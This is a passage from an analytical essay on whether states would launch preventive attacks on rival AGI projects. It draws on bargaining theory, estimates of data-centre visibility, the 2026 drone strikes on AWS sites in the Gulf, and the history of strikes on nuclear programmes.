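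Much of the article is about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a commentary on the article in Political Violence at a Glance, points out that the Bush administration believed Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme when he did not. Such mistakes are inherent in the logic of preventive war. In the example above, where war costs 1, B attacks once it thinks the shift is more than one-sixth likely. Even if B's estimates are accurate, about five out of six attacks made near that threshold will hit a state that was not about to pull ahead.

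Debs and Monteiro's reassuring result for visible investments may not carry over to AGI. The government that decides on a nuclear programme also answers for the war it might provoke. American AI companies decide how fast to build, and because they compete mainly with each other for market share, they may give little thought to the chance that China attacks the country. A threat from Beijing would therefore deter the project only if Washington was willing to restrain the company. AI also grows out of the civilian economy, which makes it harder to tell when an ordinary commercial investment has become a bid for dominance.

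Sarah Kreps suggests, in Kreps and colleagues, that a more transparent race would be safer. The theory implies that transparency helps if it comes while A can still decide to stop. If the shift is under way and A won't stop it, clearer information only raises *q*. Powell finds something similar in 1939. British leaders made concessions while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. They became more willing to fight after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, because they were increasingly confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him.

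### Where AI differs from earlier shifts

Speed is the clearest reason to think a shift in power caused by AI would be more dangerous than earlier ones. Russia's growth before 1914 took years, and a slow shift gives a rising state time to make a series of concessions to keep the peace, as in the ten-period version of the example. If an intelligence explosion compressed the shift into a few months, A would have only a few months' worth of concessions to offer. AGI might make A rich enough to compensate B generously, but A would gain that wealth only after it had lost its reason to share it.

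AGI also has no obvious limit as a prize. The example assumes that B can lose its share of the benefit and nothing more. Fearon's own formula has no such floor. In his version B attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and after the shift. With the same numbers, *p*₁ is 0.5 and *p*₂ is 0.9, so B attacks whenever *c* is below 31. A war that cost three times as much as the whole prize would still look worth fighting. The limit rises from 4 to 31 because a dominant A could go on to demand things that were never in dispute, such as B's alliances or its form of government, and a more terrible war would let it extract more by threatening one. This reasoning assumes that A could threaten war without much fear of the consequences. If B's nuclear forces survive, as the sceptics of a disarming strike expect, A's demands would meet a limit long before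 that.

The commitment problem also applies to the winner of the race. Once A has AGI, it becomes the declining state, because its monopoly will end when B catches up. Suppose that A would win a war now with a probability of 0.9 and later with a probability of 0.5, and that B makes the offers. A then attacks if war costs it less than 8, twice the limit for B in the original example. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) use a different argument and also conclude that war is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. They think war is unlikely in either case.

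Two other features of the AI case favour peace. One is that nuclear war would be enormously destructive, which Powell's model can include by assuming that war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. For patient states, war then becomes certain once B's chance of winning falls by more than *d* / (1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the fall must exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, the fall must exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A nuclear war between great powers would surely destroy more than half of whatever they were fighting over. With a limited prize, then, a deliberate nuclear war makes no sense for B even if A is certain to pull ahead.

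Uncertainty also helps prevent war, because any doubt B has about AGI's power or A's progress lowers *q*. B may also be unsure whether A wants anything that B cannot live with. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models a declining state in this position. If the declining state trusts its rival completely, a hostile rival gains a great deal by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly aims. If the declining state competes a little, short of war, a hostile rival gains less by pretending, and friendly behaviour becomes more informative. In this model, these signals can prevent war even when the power shift is large, and preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals conflict. Washington and Beijing already compete in this limited way over chips and military forces, which is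 the strategy the model supports. They also distrust each other deeply, and if either concluded that the other's aims were hostile, Fearon's model would apply again and friendly signals would not help.

### What the model leaves out

Real leaders revise their views less readily than the theory requires. When an opponent refuses to back down, a rational government should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than it had thought. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis reasoned this way. The theory's result also depends on leaders' attitude to risk. Fearon doubts that many have preferred gambling to a safe compromise, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. A leader who preferred to gamble would attack at lower values of *q* than the table gives.

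Treating a state as one actor also overlooks the people who gain from a war that leaves their country worse off. Powell models a government with a domestic rival and finds that it may reject a good settlement if fighting improves its odds of staying in power. The government then prefers a larger share of a smaller total. An authoritarian government that expected to lose power if it accepted second place in AI would therefore be tempted to fight, even if the country would be better off conceding.

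The worked example ignores the cost of the race itself. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He thought deterrence would work, but he wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best moment instead. A state that could match its rival in AI only by spending ruinously every year might reason the same way, even if it never fell behind.

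For AI, the largest gap in the standard account is that it never explains how fighting solves the commitment problem, an objection Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise in *The Armed Peace*. In the worked example, the problem disappears only because the winner is assumed to keep the prize for good. A strike on A's data centres would leave A with its researchers, its knowledge and its government, so A could rebuild. B would face the same choice again a year or two later, against an angrier opponent with better defences. If B expects this, an attack is worth much less than the figures above suggest, and only one with small losses for B is likely to be worth repeating.

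## Whether a rival could detect an AGI project and stop it

B gains little from attacking unless it can find A's project, seriously damage it, and do so again once A has recovered. Finding the project is the easiest of these tasks, because much of it is very large and out in the open.

### What a rival can see

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. Outsiders can measure these buildings without spies, as the research organisation Epoch AI does in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It finds sites through company announcements, news reports and databases, then studies satellite images, permits and sometimes drone or thermal pictures. If it cannot learn how many chips a site has, it estimates the power supply from the cooling equipment visible outside. Its power estimates fall within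 a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

The method also works on Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with chips equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 processors. That is 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

By late November 2026 Epoch AI covered 96 AI data centres, whose computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts between them. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11. Four of the largest sites are in the United States:

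| Site | Power for computing (megawatts) | Computing (thousands of H100 equivalents) | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019 | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818 | Anthropic |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769 | Microsoft, OpenAI |

These four sites and a fifth in Malaysia account for about a quarter of the power at all 96. Ownership is more concentrated than location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice today's record.

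Even so, much of the world's AI computing remains out of view. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites then in its database accounted for 44 percent of the total. Smaller sites are harder to find, and together they have a lot of computing power. An intelligence agency would presumably find many that Epoch misses, but a government that wanted to hide a project could spread it across ordinary-looking buildings and accept some loss of efficiency.

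### What stays hidden

B may know the size and location of every large site in A and still not know what A is doing there. A data centre can run many jobs at once or serve several customers. A might use the same chips to answer chatbot queries one month and to design new AI systems the next, and the building would look the same in satellite images.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much as chips and buildings. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies had on comparable models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Rivals learned of R1 when DeepSeek published it, but a government that kept such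 a model secret could have left them unaware for much longer. The Modern War Institute has also questioned the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

Spies inside a laboratory would learn more than satellites can, but perhaps not enough to judge how capable a new model will be. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve a great deal after its main training, through further tuning and through software that lets it work on its own. A foreign agent who stole the training plan would learn what abilities the developers hoped for, but the finished model's abilities might differ.

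American AI projects are more exposed to Chinese spying than Chinese projects are to American spying. Arnold calls security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax", and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say much the same of most laboratories. American agencies face a harder task in China, where companies have close ties to the state and counterintelligence officers work under few legal limits, although many Chinese firms publish their models. If the United States is ahead, China has both the stronger motive to attack and the better view of its rival's work. This makes the third premise more plausible in the case that worries most writers. But a government that began to fear sabotage would tighten security. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think AI projects are probably both visible and vulnerable while training needs many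 thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

Automated research might give the least warning. If A's leading laboratory set many AI systems to design their own successors, they could run on chips A already owns, so A would not need to build a new site or place a conspicuous order. B would have to learn of the project from a spy, a leak or its results. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years, while a critic they answer thinks days to weeks is possible. If B needs three months to be sure of what it has found, two to decide and one to act, a twelve-month process leaves it six months to spare and a six-month process leaves it none. Preparing its sabotage in advance could save B time, but would not help it to be sure sooner.

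A rival that watches closely can still misread what it sees. Arnold imagines American analysts who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. A rough calculation shows how common such mistakes could be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that A is making a real bid for dominance, and that B's agencies would raise the alarm in 80 percent of the years when A is making one and 10 percent of the years when it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30 percent, so about seven in ten attacks prompted by an alarm would hit a country that was making no bid. In the bargaining example, where the whole prize was worth 10, a 30 percent chance is enough to make B attack if war would cost it 2, but not if war would cost it 3.

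Poor visibility into a rival's program can therefore prevent an attack or provoke one, as it did in Iraq in 2003. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, correctly, that any race towards superintelligence carries this danger, whether or not governments adopt a policy of deterrence.

An attacker who wants only to slow A down also needs less information. It could damage the largest data centers without knowing which one holds the dangerous model. But this would hit the computers behind banks, shops and hospitals too, and A would treat that as an attack on the country.

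### Three ways to disable a project

B could sabotage the project in secret, attack its networks openly, or destroy it with missiles, drones or bombs. No government is publicly known to have tried any of these against an AGI project, so the comparison below rests on judgement.

| Method | Likely effect | Deniability | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Loss of days to months of work | Good at first, worse with each repetition | Low for a single act |
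| Open cyberattack | Wider disruption, probably for days or weeks | Little | Moderate, and high if civilians suffer |
| Kinetic strike | Loss of the site for months or years | Almost none | Very high against a nuclear power |

Covert sabotage is the cheapest option and probably the least effective. Developers save versions of a model as they train it and measure its performance closely. If they find tampering, they can return to the last sound version. They lose the work done since then and the time they spend investigating, so the damage depends mainly on how long the tampering goes unnoticed.

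Sabotage might damage only some of a project's hardware. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. MIRI expects operators to notice an attack on AI chips and stop it before it spreads to most of them, if necessary by cutting the power, because the chips vary in design and are housed in buildings run by different companies.

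One reply is that the rival needs only to delay the project, but the length of the delay depends on the scale of its interference. If constant interference took up a tenth of a laboratory's working time, a two-year project would take less than three months longer. If it took up half, the project would take four years, but the rival could hardly hide a campaign of that size.

An open cyberattack can hit many sites at once because the attacker does not need to keep it secret. It also shows A that B is serious. The risk is that A may not treat it as a lesser kind of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. A power grid that serves both a data centre and a city would certainly count as critical infrastructure, though a laboratory's network may not.

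A missile strike is the only method that reliably destroys the chips. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that modern AI data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. This makes them good targets, but a rival could not plausibly deny bombing one.

B could also cut off A's supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. This would slow A's expansion but leave its existing chips running. It would therefore do least to stop automated research, which might give the least warning.

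### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Fortune (2026) reported that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

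The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water that put out the fires ruined more equipment. AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so that the region can survive the loss of one. In the UAE the drones disabled two of the three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this broke the usual recovery plans, which assume that a fire or a power cut hits one place at a time. Several large UAE banks and payment companies reported disruption, as did the delivery platform Careem.

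Recovery was slow. AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain in April, which took the whole region offline. At the end of that month it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September AWS gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). More than six months after the attack, it was still working on the other two UAE zones, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

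Iran does not seem to have been trying to slow anyone's AI research. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS runs work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment. Tom's Hardware could not determine early on whether Iran had aimed at AWS sites at all, and the Bahrain site, which Iran later called a deliberate target, is the one that a drone only landed near.

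*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran. But nobody knows whether Iran's drones affected any military computing, and an Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that the government keeps its classified work in facilities inside the United States. At most, Iran attacked computers that it believed were helping its enemy in a war already under way, whereas a preventive attack on an AGI project would aim at a capability that did not yet exist.

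The strikes are still good evidence that a few drones can close a data centre for months. An attack on an AI data centre would do more damage. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* explains that AI sites tend to be far larger than the cloud sites Iran hit, and so easier to hit, and that each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion. At that price, replacing New Carlisle would cost more than $50 billion.

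The Gulf case is much weaker evidence of whether China could or would attack New Carlisle. The Gulf sites were within 200 miles of Iran, which fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war. New Carlisle is in Indiana, so China would need something like an intercontinental missile to hit it from home, and American commanders could not tell while the missile was in flight whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Iran was also already at war, and the UAE has no nuclear weapons, so the attacks added little to the risks Iran already faced, whereas China would be starting a war with a nuclear power.

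Distance and the fear of retaliation protect American data centres more than their physical defences do. Kahn describes fences, cameras and access controls meant to stop people on the ground, and exposed cooling and power equipment that an attacker could disable without touching the chips. Distance and deterrence give less protection to American computing abroad. The UAE has planned a 5-gigawatt complex with OpenAI as its first tenant. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's site there would have the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips by the start of 2028, nearly twice as many as Colossus 2 has now. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September, and the project seems to have stalled. If it goes ahead, a rival could destroy a large share of an American company's computing without striking American soil, which would be a smaller and more tempting step than bombing a data centre in Indiana.

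### Recovering from an attack

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that its owner can copy to other sites. After the Gulf strikes, most AWS customers in the UAE resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, while in Bahrain customers lost whatever they had not moved in time. A laboratory that keeps its weights in several places would lose computing capacity in an attack but would still have its model. However, each copy also gives spies another chance to steal the weights. A has reason to fear both bombing, which favors keeping many copies, and theft, which favors keeping few.

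Developers also spread their computing across many places. Epoch AI lists six sites that Anthropic uses and more than a dozen for Google DeepMind. Anthropic shares one of its six, Colossus 2, with other companies. New Carlisle, one of the other five, is projected to have about 40 percent of those five sites' combined computing this autumn. Destroying it would do Anthropic great harm but leave it with more than half of its capacity.

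The first table gives a rough measure of what an attacker would gain by destroying the largest sites. The record for computing at a single site doubles every seven months, so the gap between two sites can be converted into months of growth. If B destroyed Colossus 2, the largest remaining site would be Abilene, which has about 92 percent as much computing, so the record would fall back by less than a month. To set it back by almost six months, B would have to destroy all four sites in the table, which are in four different American states. The largest remaining site would then be Google's at Pryor, Oklahoma, with 637,000 H100 equivalents. The real loss would be larger, because a company cannot simply move into a competitor's data centre, and frightened investors might stop building. Washington could reduce the loss by ordering companies to share their machines.

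The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI. A government that treated the loss of one as a wartime emergency might rebuild it faster, if it could still get chips.

A could also make its sites harder to hit. After the strikes, officials in the UAE suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences nearby. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such hardening takes so much time and money that it would seriously hurt A's competitiveness. This is a good point in favour of the attacker, because A would slow itself down preparing for an attack that might never come. But the argument weakens as the stakes rise, because a government that expected AGI to decide the world's future would probably pay for deep tunnels, as governments paid for missile silos.

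Knowledge is the hardest thing to destroy. A's researchers could repeat the work with fewer mistakes, and some of what they know may have spread to other companies and countries.

Evidence from tabletop exercises points the same way. MIRI describes two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing progress on both sides without stopping it. The MIRI analyst had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small. Players also rely on the organisers' assumptions about how well sabotage works, so the exercises are a better test of how people behave under those assumptions than of the assumptions themselves.

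### What a delay is worth

Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can check on each other reliably. It does not have to end an AI project permanently, so the survival of A's researchers and copies of its weights is a weaker objection. B only has to keep A from having the chips and the undisturbed time to use them.

B may not be able to keep this up for long. If B is two years behind and each successful attack delays A by three months, B needs eight of them to catch up before A finishes. Each attack will also make A more alert and give it better evidence of who is responsible. A single three-month delay would matter only if B were already close behind or had an urgent use for the time.

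A would also strike back at B's projects. Suppose that A is twelve months ahead and that mutual sabotage slows both countries to 60 percent of their normal pace. A would reach AGI later, but if the sabotage continued, B would get there twenty months after A instead of twelve, and A's monopoly would last longer. Sabotage therefore helps B catch up only if B can slow A's project more than A can slow B's.

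Even if a delay never narrowed the gap, B could still gain by using the extra months to protect its nuclear deterrent. Sabotaging B's AI projects would do little to slow that work.

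## What past attacks on nuclear programmes show

Whether B would attack depends on the fourth premise, that attacking looks less bad than subordination. The closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which also threatened to change the balance of power permanently. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Governments have also considered attacks and decided against them. Those cases matter most for AI because the targets were great powers.

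### Attacks considered and dropped

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some American officers and officials wanted to act before the Soviet Union could use nuclear weapons, as Gentile recounts in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000). The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini proposed redefining aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed that the president should consider this. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The same year, the head of the air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College after he recommended preventive war in an interview. According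 to Time's *Background For War*, ordinary Americans kept discussing the idea after President Truman had quietened his officials.

Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war against the Soviet Union. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Many Americans thought their country should never strike first, and such a war also looked hard to win. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight. Meanwhile the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe.

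*NSC 68*, a secret 1950 review of American strategy, listed four options: isolation, existing policy, war and a rapid build-up of strength. It judged that the United States was losing ground militarily but probably still had enough atomic weapons to open the way to victory in a long war. According to the theory of commitment problems, those beliefs should make a declining state attack, but *NSC 68* recommended the build-up. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately wondered whether to start a war at the best moment, but he did not start one.

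President Kennedy went further against China. One adviser recalled that he thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his administration did much more than talk about preventing one. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China, ranging from propaganda to sabotage, a blockade and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. By December they had a plan for conventional air raids, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. The CIA and Taiwan's government also discussed dropping commandos. Kennedy, who had approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier, asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men that far into China without losing the planes.

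Kennedy badly wanted Soviet help, or at least consent, for action against China's nuclear programme. The Joint Chiefs thought this might decide whether China escalated or gave in. But when Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in Moscow in July 1963, Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". The Soviet ambassador in Washington turned down similar approaches in May 1963 and September 1964.

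Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not alter the military balance in Asia for the indefinite future, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike the United States. In a 1964 study of possible attacks, he estimated that an attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground behind stronger air defences. He also warned that American intelligence might have missed some of the sites, and that China might hit back at Taiwan or at American bases in Asia. In the inequality given earlier, Robert Johnson's work lowered the estimate of *L*, the loss from letting the rival succeed, while Moscow's refusal kept *C*, the cost of attacking, high.

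In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his advisers that a Chinese nuclear test was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". He was running for election as the peace candidate, and he did not want the conflict in Vietnam to become a war with China. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

A raid could easily have failed. China's first bomb used uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which American intelligence still thought was unfinished months after it had begun making bomb material. American analysts expected the bomb to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, which made Baotou an obvious target for the commandos, but there was no such reactor there. Kennedy's worst fears also proved wrong, as China did not use its new weapons to launch a wave of aggression. Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done more harm than good.

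In August 1969, during fighting on its border with China, the Soviet Union threatened action against China's nuclear forces, though Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant to carry this out. Its reasons for holding back are less clear than those of the United States in 1964. China had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs, so if a strike had missed a few weapons, China could have destroyed a Soviet city in response. A strike could also have started a long land war with the world's most populous country. The Soviet Union could not be sure how the United States would react, and historians still disagree about whether President Nixon considered giving tacit support. Border talks opened that October, so the threat may have helped the Soviet Union get what it wanted without an attack.

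### Attacks carried out

States have been much bolder against weaker opponents. Most experts attribute the Stuxnet worm to Israel and the United States, though neither has acknowledged creating it.

| Attack | Delay, as far as is known | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Disputed; Iraq was close to a bomb ten years later | No military response; the UN Security Council condemned Israel |
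| Israel bombs a Syrian reactor, September 2007 | Apparently permanent | None |
| Stuxnet damages centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, 2009–10 | Estimates run from a few months to about two years | No open military response; American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Early estimates ran from a few months to about two years | Missiles fired at Israel and at an American base in Qatar |
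| The United States and Israel go to war with Iran, February 2026 | Unknown | Missile and drone attacks across the Gulf; disruption of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz |

Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-supplied Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun to operate. Critics of the raid doubt that the reactor was well suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and expect that Iraq would have lost its foreign fuel supply if it had tried. Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the work. Iraq might have succeeded if Saddam had not given an American-led coalition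 cause to bomb the site again in 1991. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which a successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

It is hard to prove from one case that attacking a nuclear programme can speed it up. Iraq was at war with Iran in 1981, and Saddam might well have wanted a bomb by the middle of the decade even if Israel had not bombed his reactor that year. A working reactor would have made it easier to build one. The raid did not end Iraq's programme, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

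Israel's attack on Syria went much better for the attacker. Syria had secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, apparently with North Korean help. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, and Syria cleared away the ruins and denied that the building had been a reactor. This made it easy for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Syria also had little to rebuild with, because the project depended on one building and on foreign expertise. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal International Security, warns that results differ with the target. A carefully limited attack may halt a programme for a time, but a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by working harder and in secret.

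Iran had those skills. Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing their operators normal readings, and it ruined about a thousand of them. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then operating in Iran, according to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026). They probably spared much of the uranium. Associated Press' *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* describes satellite images of a truck carrying 18 containers into a tunnel at Isfahan four days before Israel's first attack. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thinks at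 least 200 kilograms of uranium are still there.

The attackers also knew much less about the programme afterwards. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for the country's uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or what state it was in.

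Grossi told the UN Security Council in autumn 2026 that his agency had seen no repair work at any of the bombed sites since June 2025, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. That makes the shortest estimates of the delay look too low, at least for sites visible by satellite. Iran may have chosen not to rebuild, may fear another attack, or may be working somewhere else.

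Iran had not rebuilt, but the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. They gave the nuclear programme as one reason, although the IAEA had no credible sign of a coordinated effort to build a bomb. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also cited Iran's growing stock of missiles and drones. The strikes damaged Natanz again, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief*. Iran retaliated far more heavily than before, including with drone attacks on Amazon's data centres. Israel and the United States may have expected another mild response, since Iraq, Syria and, in 2025, Iran had all done fairly little when attacked. The war was still going on nine months later. Grossi warned that some factions in Tehran might now conclude that Iran needs a nuclear weapon, much as Saddam did after Osirak.

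### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested statistically which conditions made such cases more likely. They found three: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the bomb, and opposed foreign policy interests.

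Past violence has a clear effect in Fuhrmann and Kreps's data, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. A result like that would be very unlikely if past violence made no difference. Another team reproduced the figure in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether Fuhrmann and Kreps chose the right cases. The later attacks on Syria and Iran also fit the pattern, since both governments were autocratic and had long, violent quarrels with Israel.

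Fuhrmann and Kreps also found, contrary to the usual view, that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted major consequences when they thought the other side's bomb would be a serious threat. This supports the fourth premise. But no target in their study had nuclear weapons, so the retaliation attackers risked was far weaker than what China or the United States could inflict today. The data also include attacks that governments considered but did not carry out, such as one on China in 1963–64, when fear of retaliation was one of several reasons for restraint.

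If the three conditions also held for AI, they would make an American attack on a Chinese project more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one. The two countries fought each other in Korea and have opposed interests, which raises the risk equally for both, but only China has the kind of government that the study links with being attacked. The study's results cannot show whether these conditions would outweigh the deterrent effect of China's nuclear forces.

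### Great powers and weak states

All five attacks in the table hit a state that was weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union in the late 1940s and China in the 1960s were not attacked, although the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and China had none when Kennedy was considering his options. Even without nuclear weapons, both could have retaliated severely. The Soviet army could have taken much of Western Europe, and China could have attacked Taiwan. Both were also large countries with enough scientists to restart their programmes.

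North Korea fits this explanation. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea was poor and was not known to have a usable nuclear weapon, but its artillery could shell Seoul. The administration made a deal instead of attacking. So a target's protection may come from the harm it can do to something the attacker values, and nuclear weapons are only the most extreme way of doing such harm.

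The three cases of restraint towards great powers are a very small sample. If the cases were independent and a state in this position had a fixed 63 percent chance of attacking, all three would still end without an attack about one time in twenty. These cases therefore rule out only the view that such attacks are nearly inevitable. The five attacks on weaker states are no better a sample, because Israel probably took part in all of them and three were aimed at Iran. They may reflect Israeli policy more than the behaviour of states in general.

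### What carries over to AI

In most of these cases, as in Russell's proposal, a stronger state wanted to stop a weaker one from catching up. The closest parallel to B, which trails A, is the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it faced an American nuclear monopoly. Its spies stole American designs and its scientists built a bomb. But Soviet bombers could hardly have reached the American plants and returned, so Moscow's restraint shows little about what it would have done with better weapons. A state that trails in AI can also steal from its rival, which is cheaper and safer than attacking.

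The stakes may also differ. A nuclear weapon mainly protects the state that has it, and Robert Johnson could show that Chinese nuclear weapons would not let China dominate Asia. If AGI did threaten lasting dominance, a similar study might alarm a government instead of calming it. Leaders would have less reason to trust a reassuring answer, because nobody has the experience of AGI that strategists in 1963 had of nuclear weapons.

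Governments ran the nuclear programmes, whereas private companies do most of the leading work on AI. Civilian status alone would probably give a company little protection. Osirak was officially a research reactor and Iran has always called its programme peaceful, yet both were attacked. But few people depended on Osirak or Natanz from day to day, so an attack on a data centre that serves civilians, some of them abroad, would anger many more governments. The attacker would also have to disable several competing laboratories, because if it destroyed only one, the others would gain its customers and perhaps its staff. A laboratory can also save a model by copying its weights, whereas Iran had to move its uranium by truck, in view of satellites.

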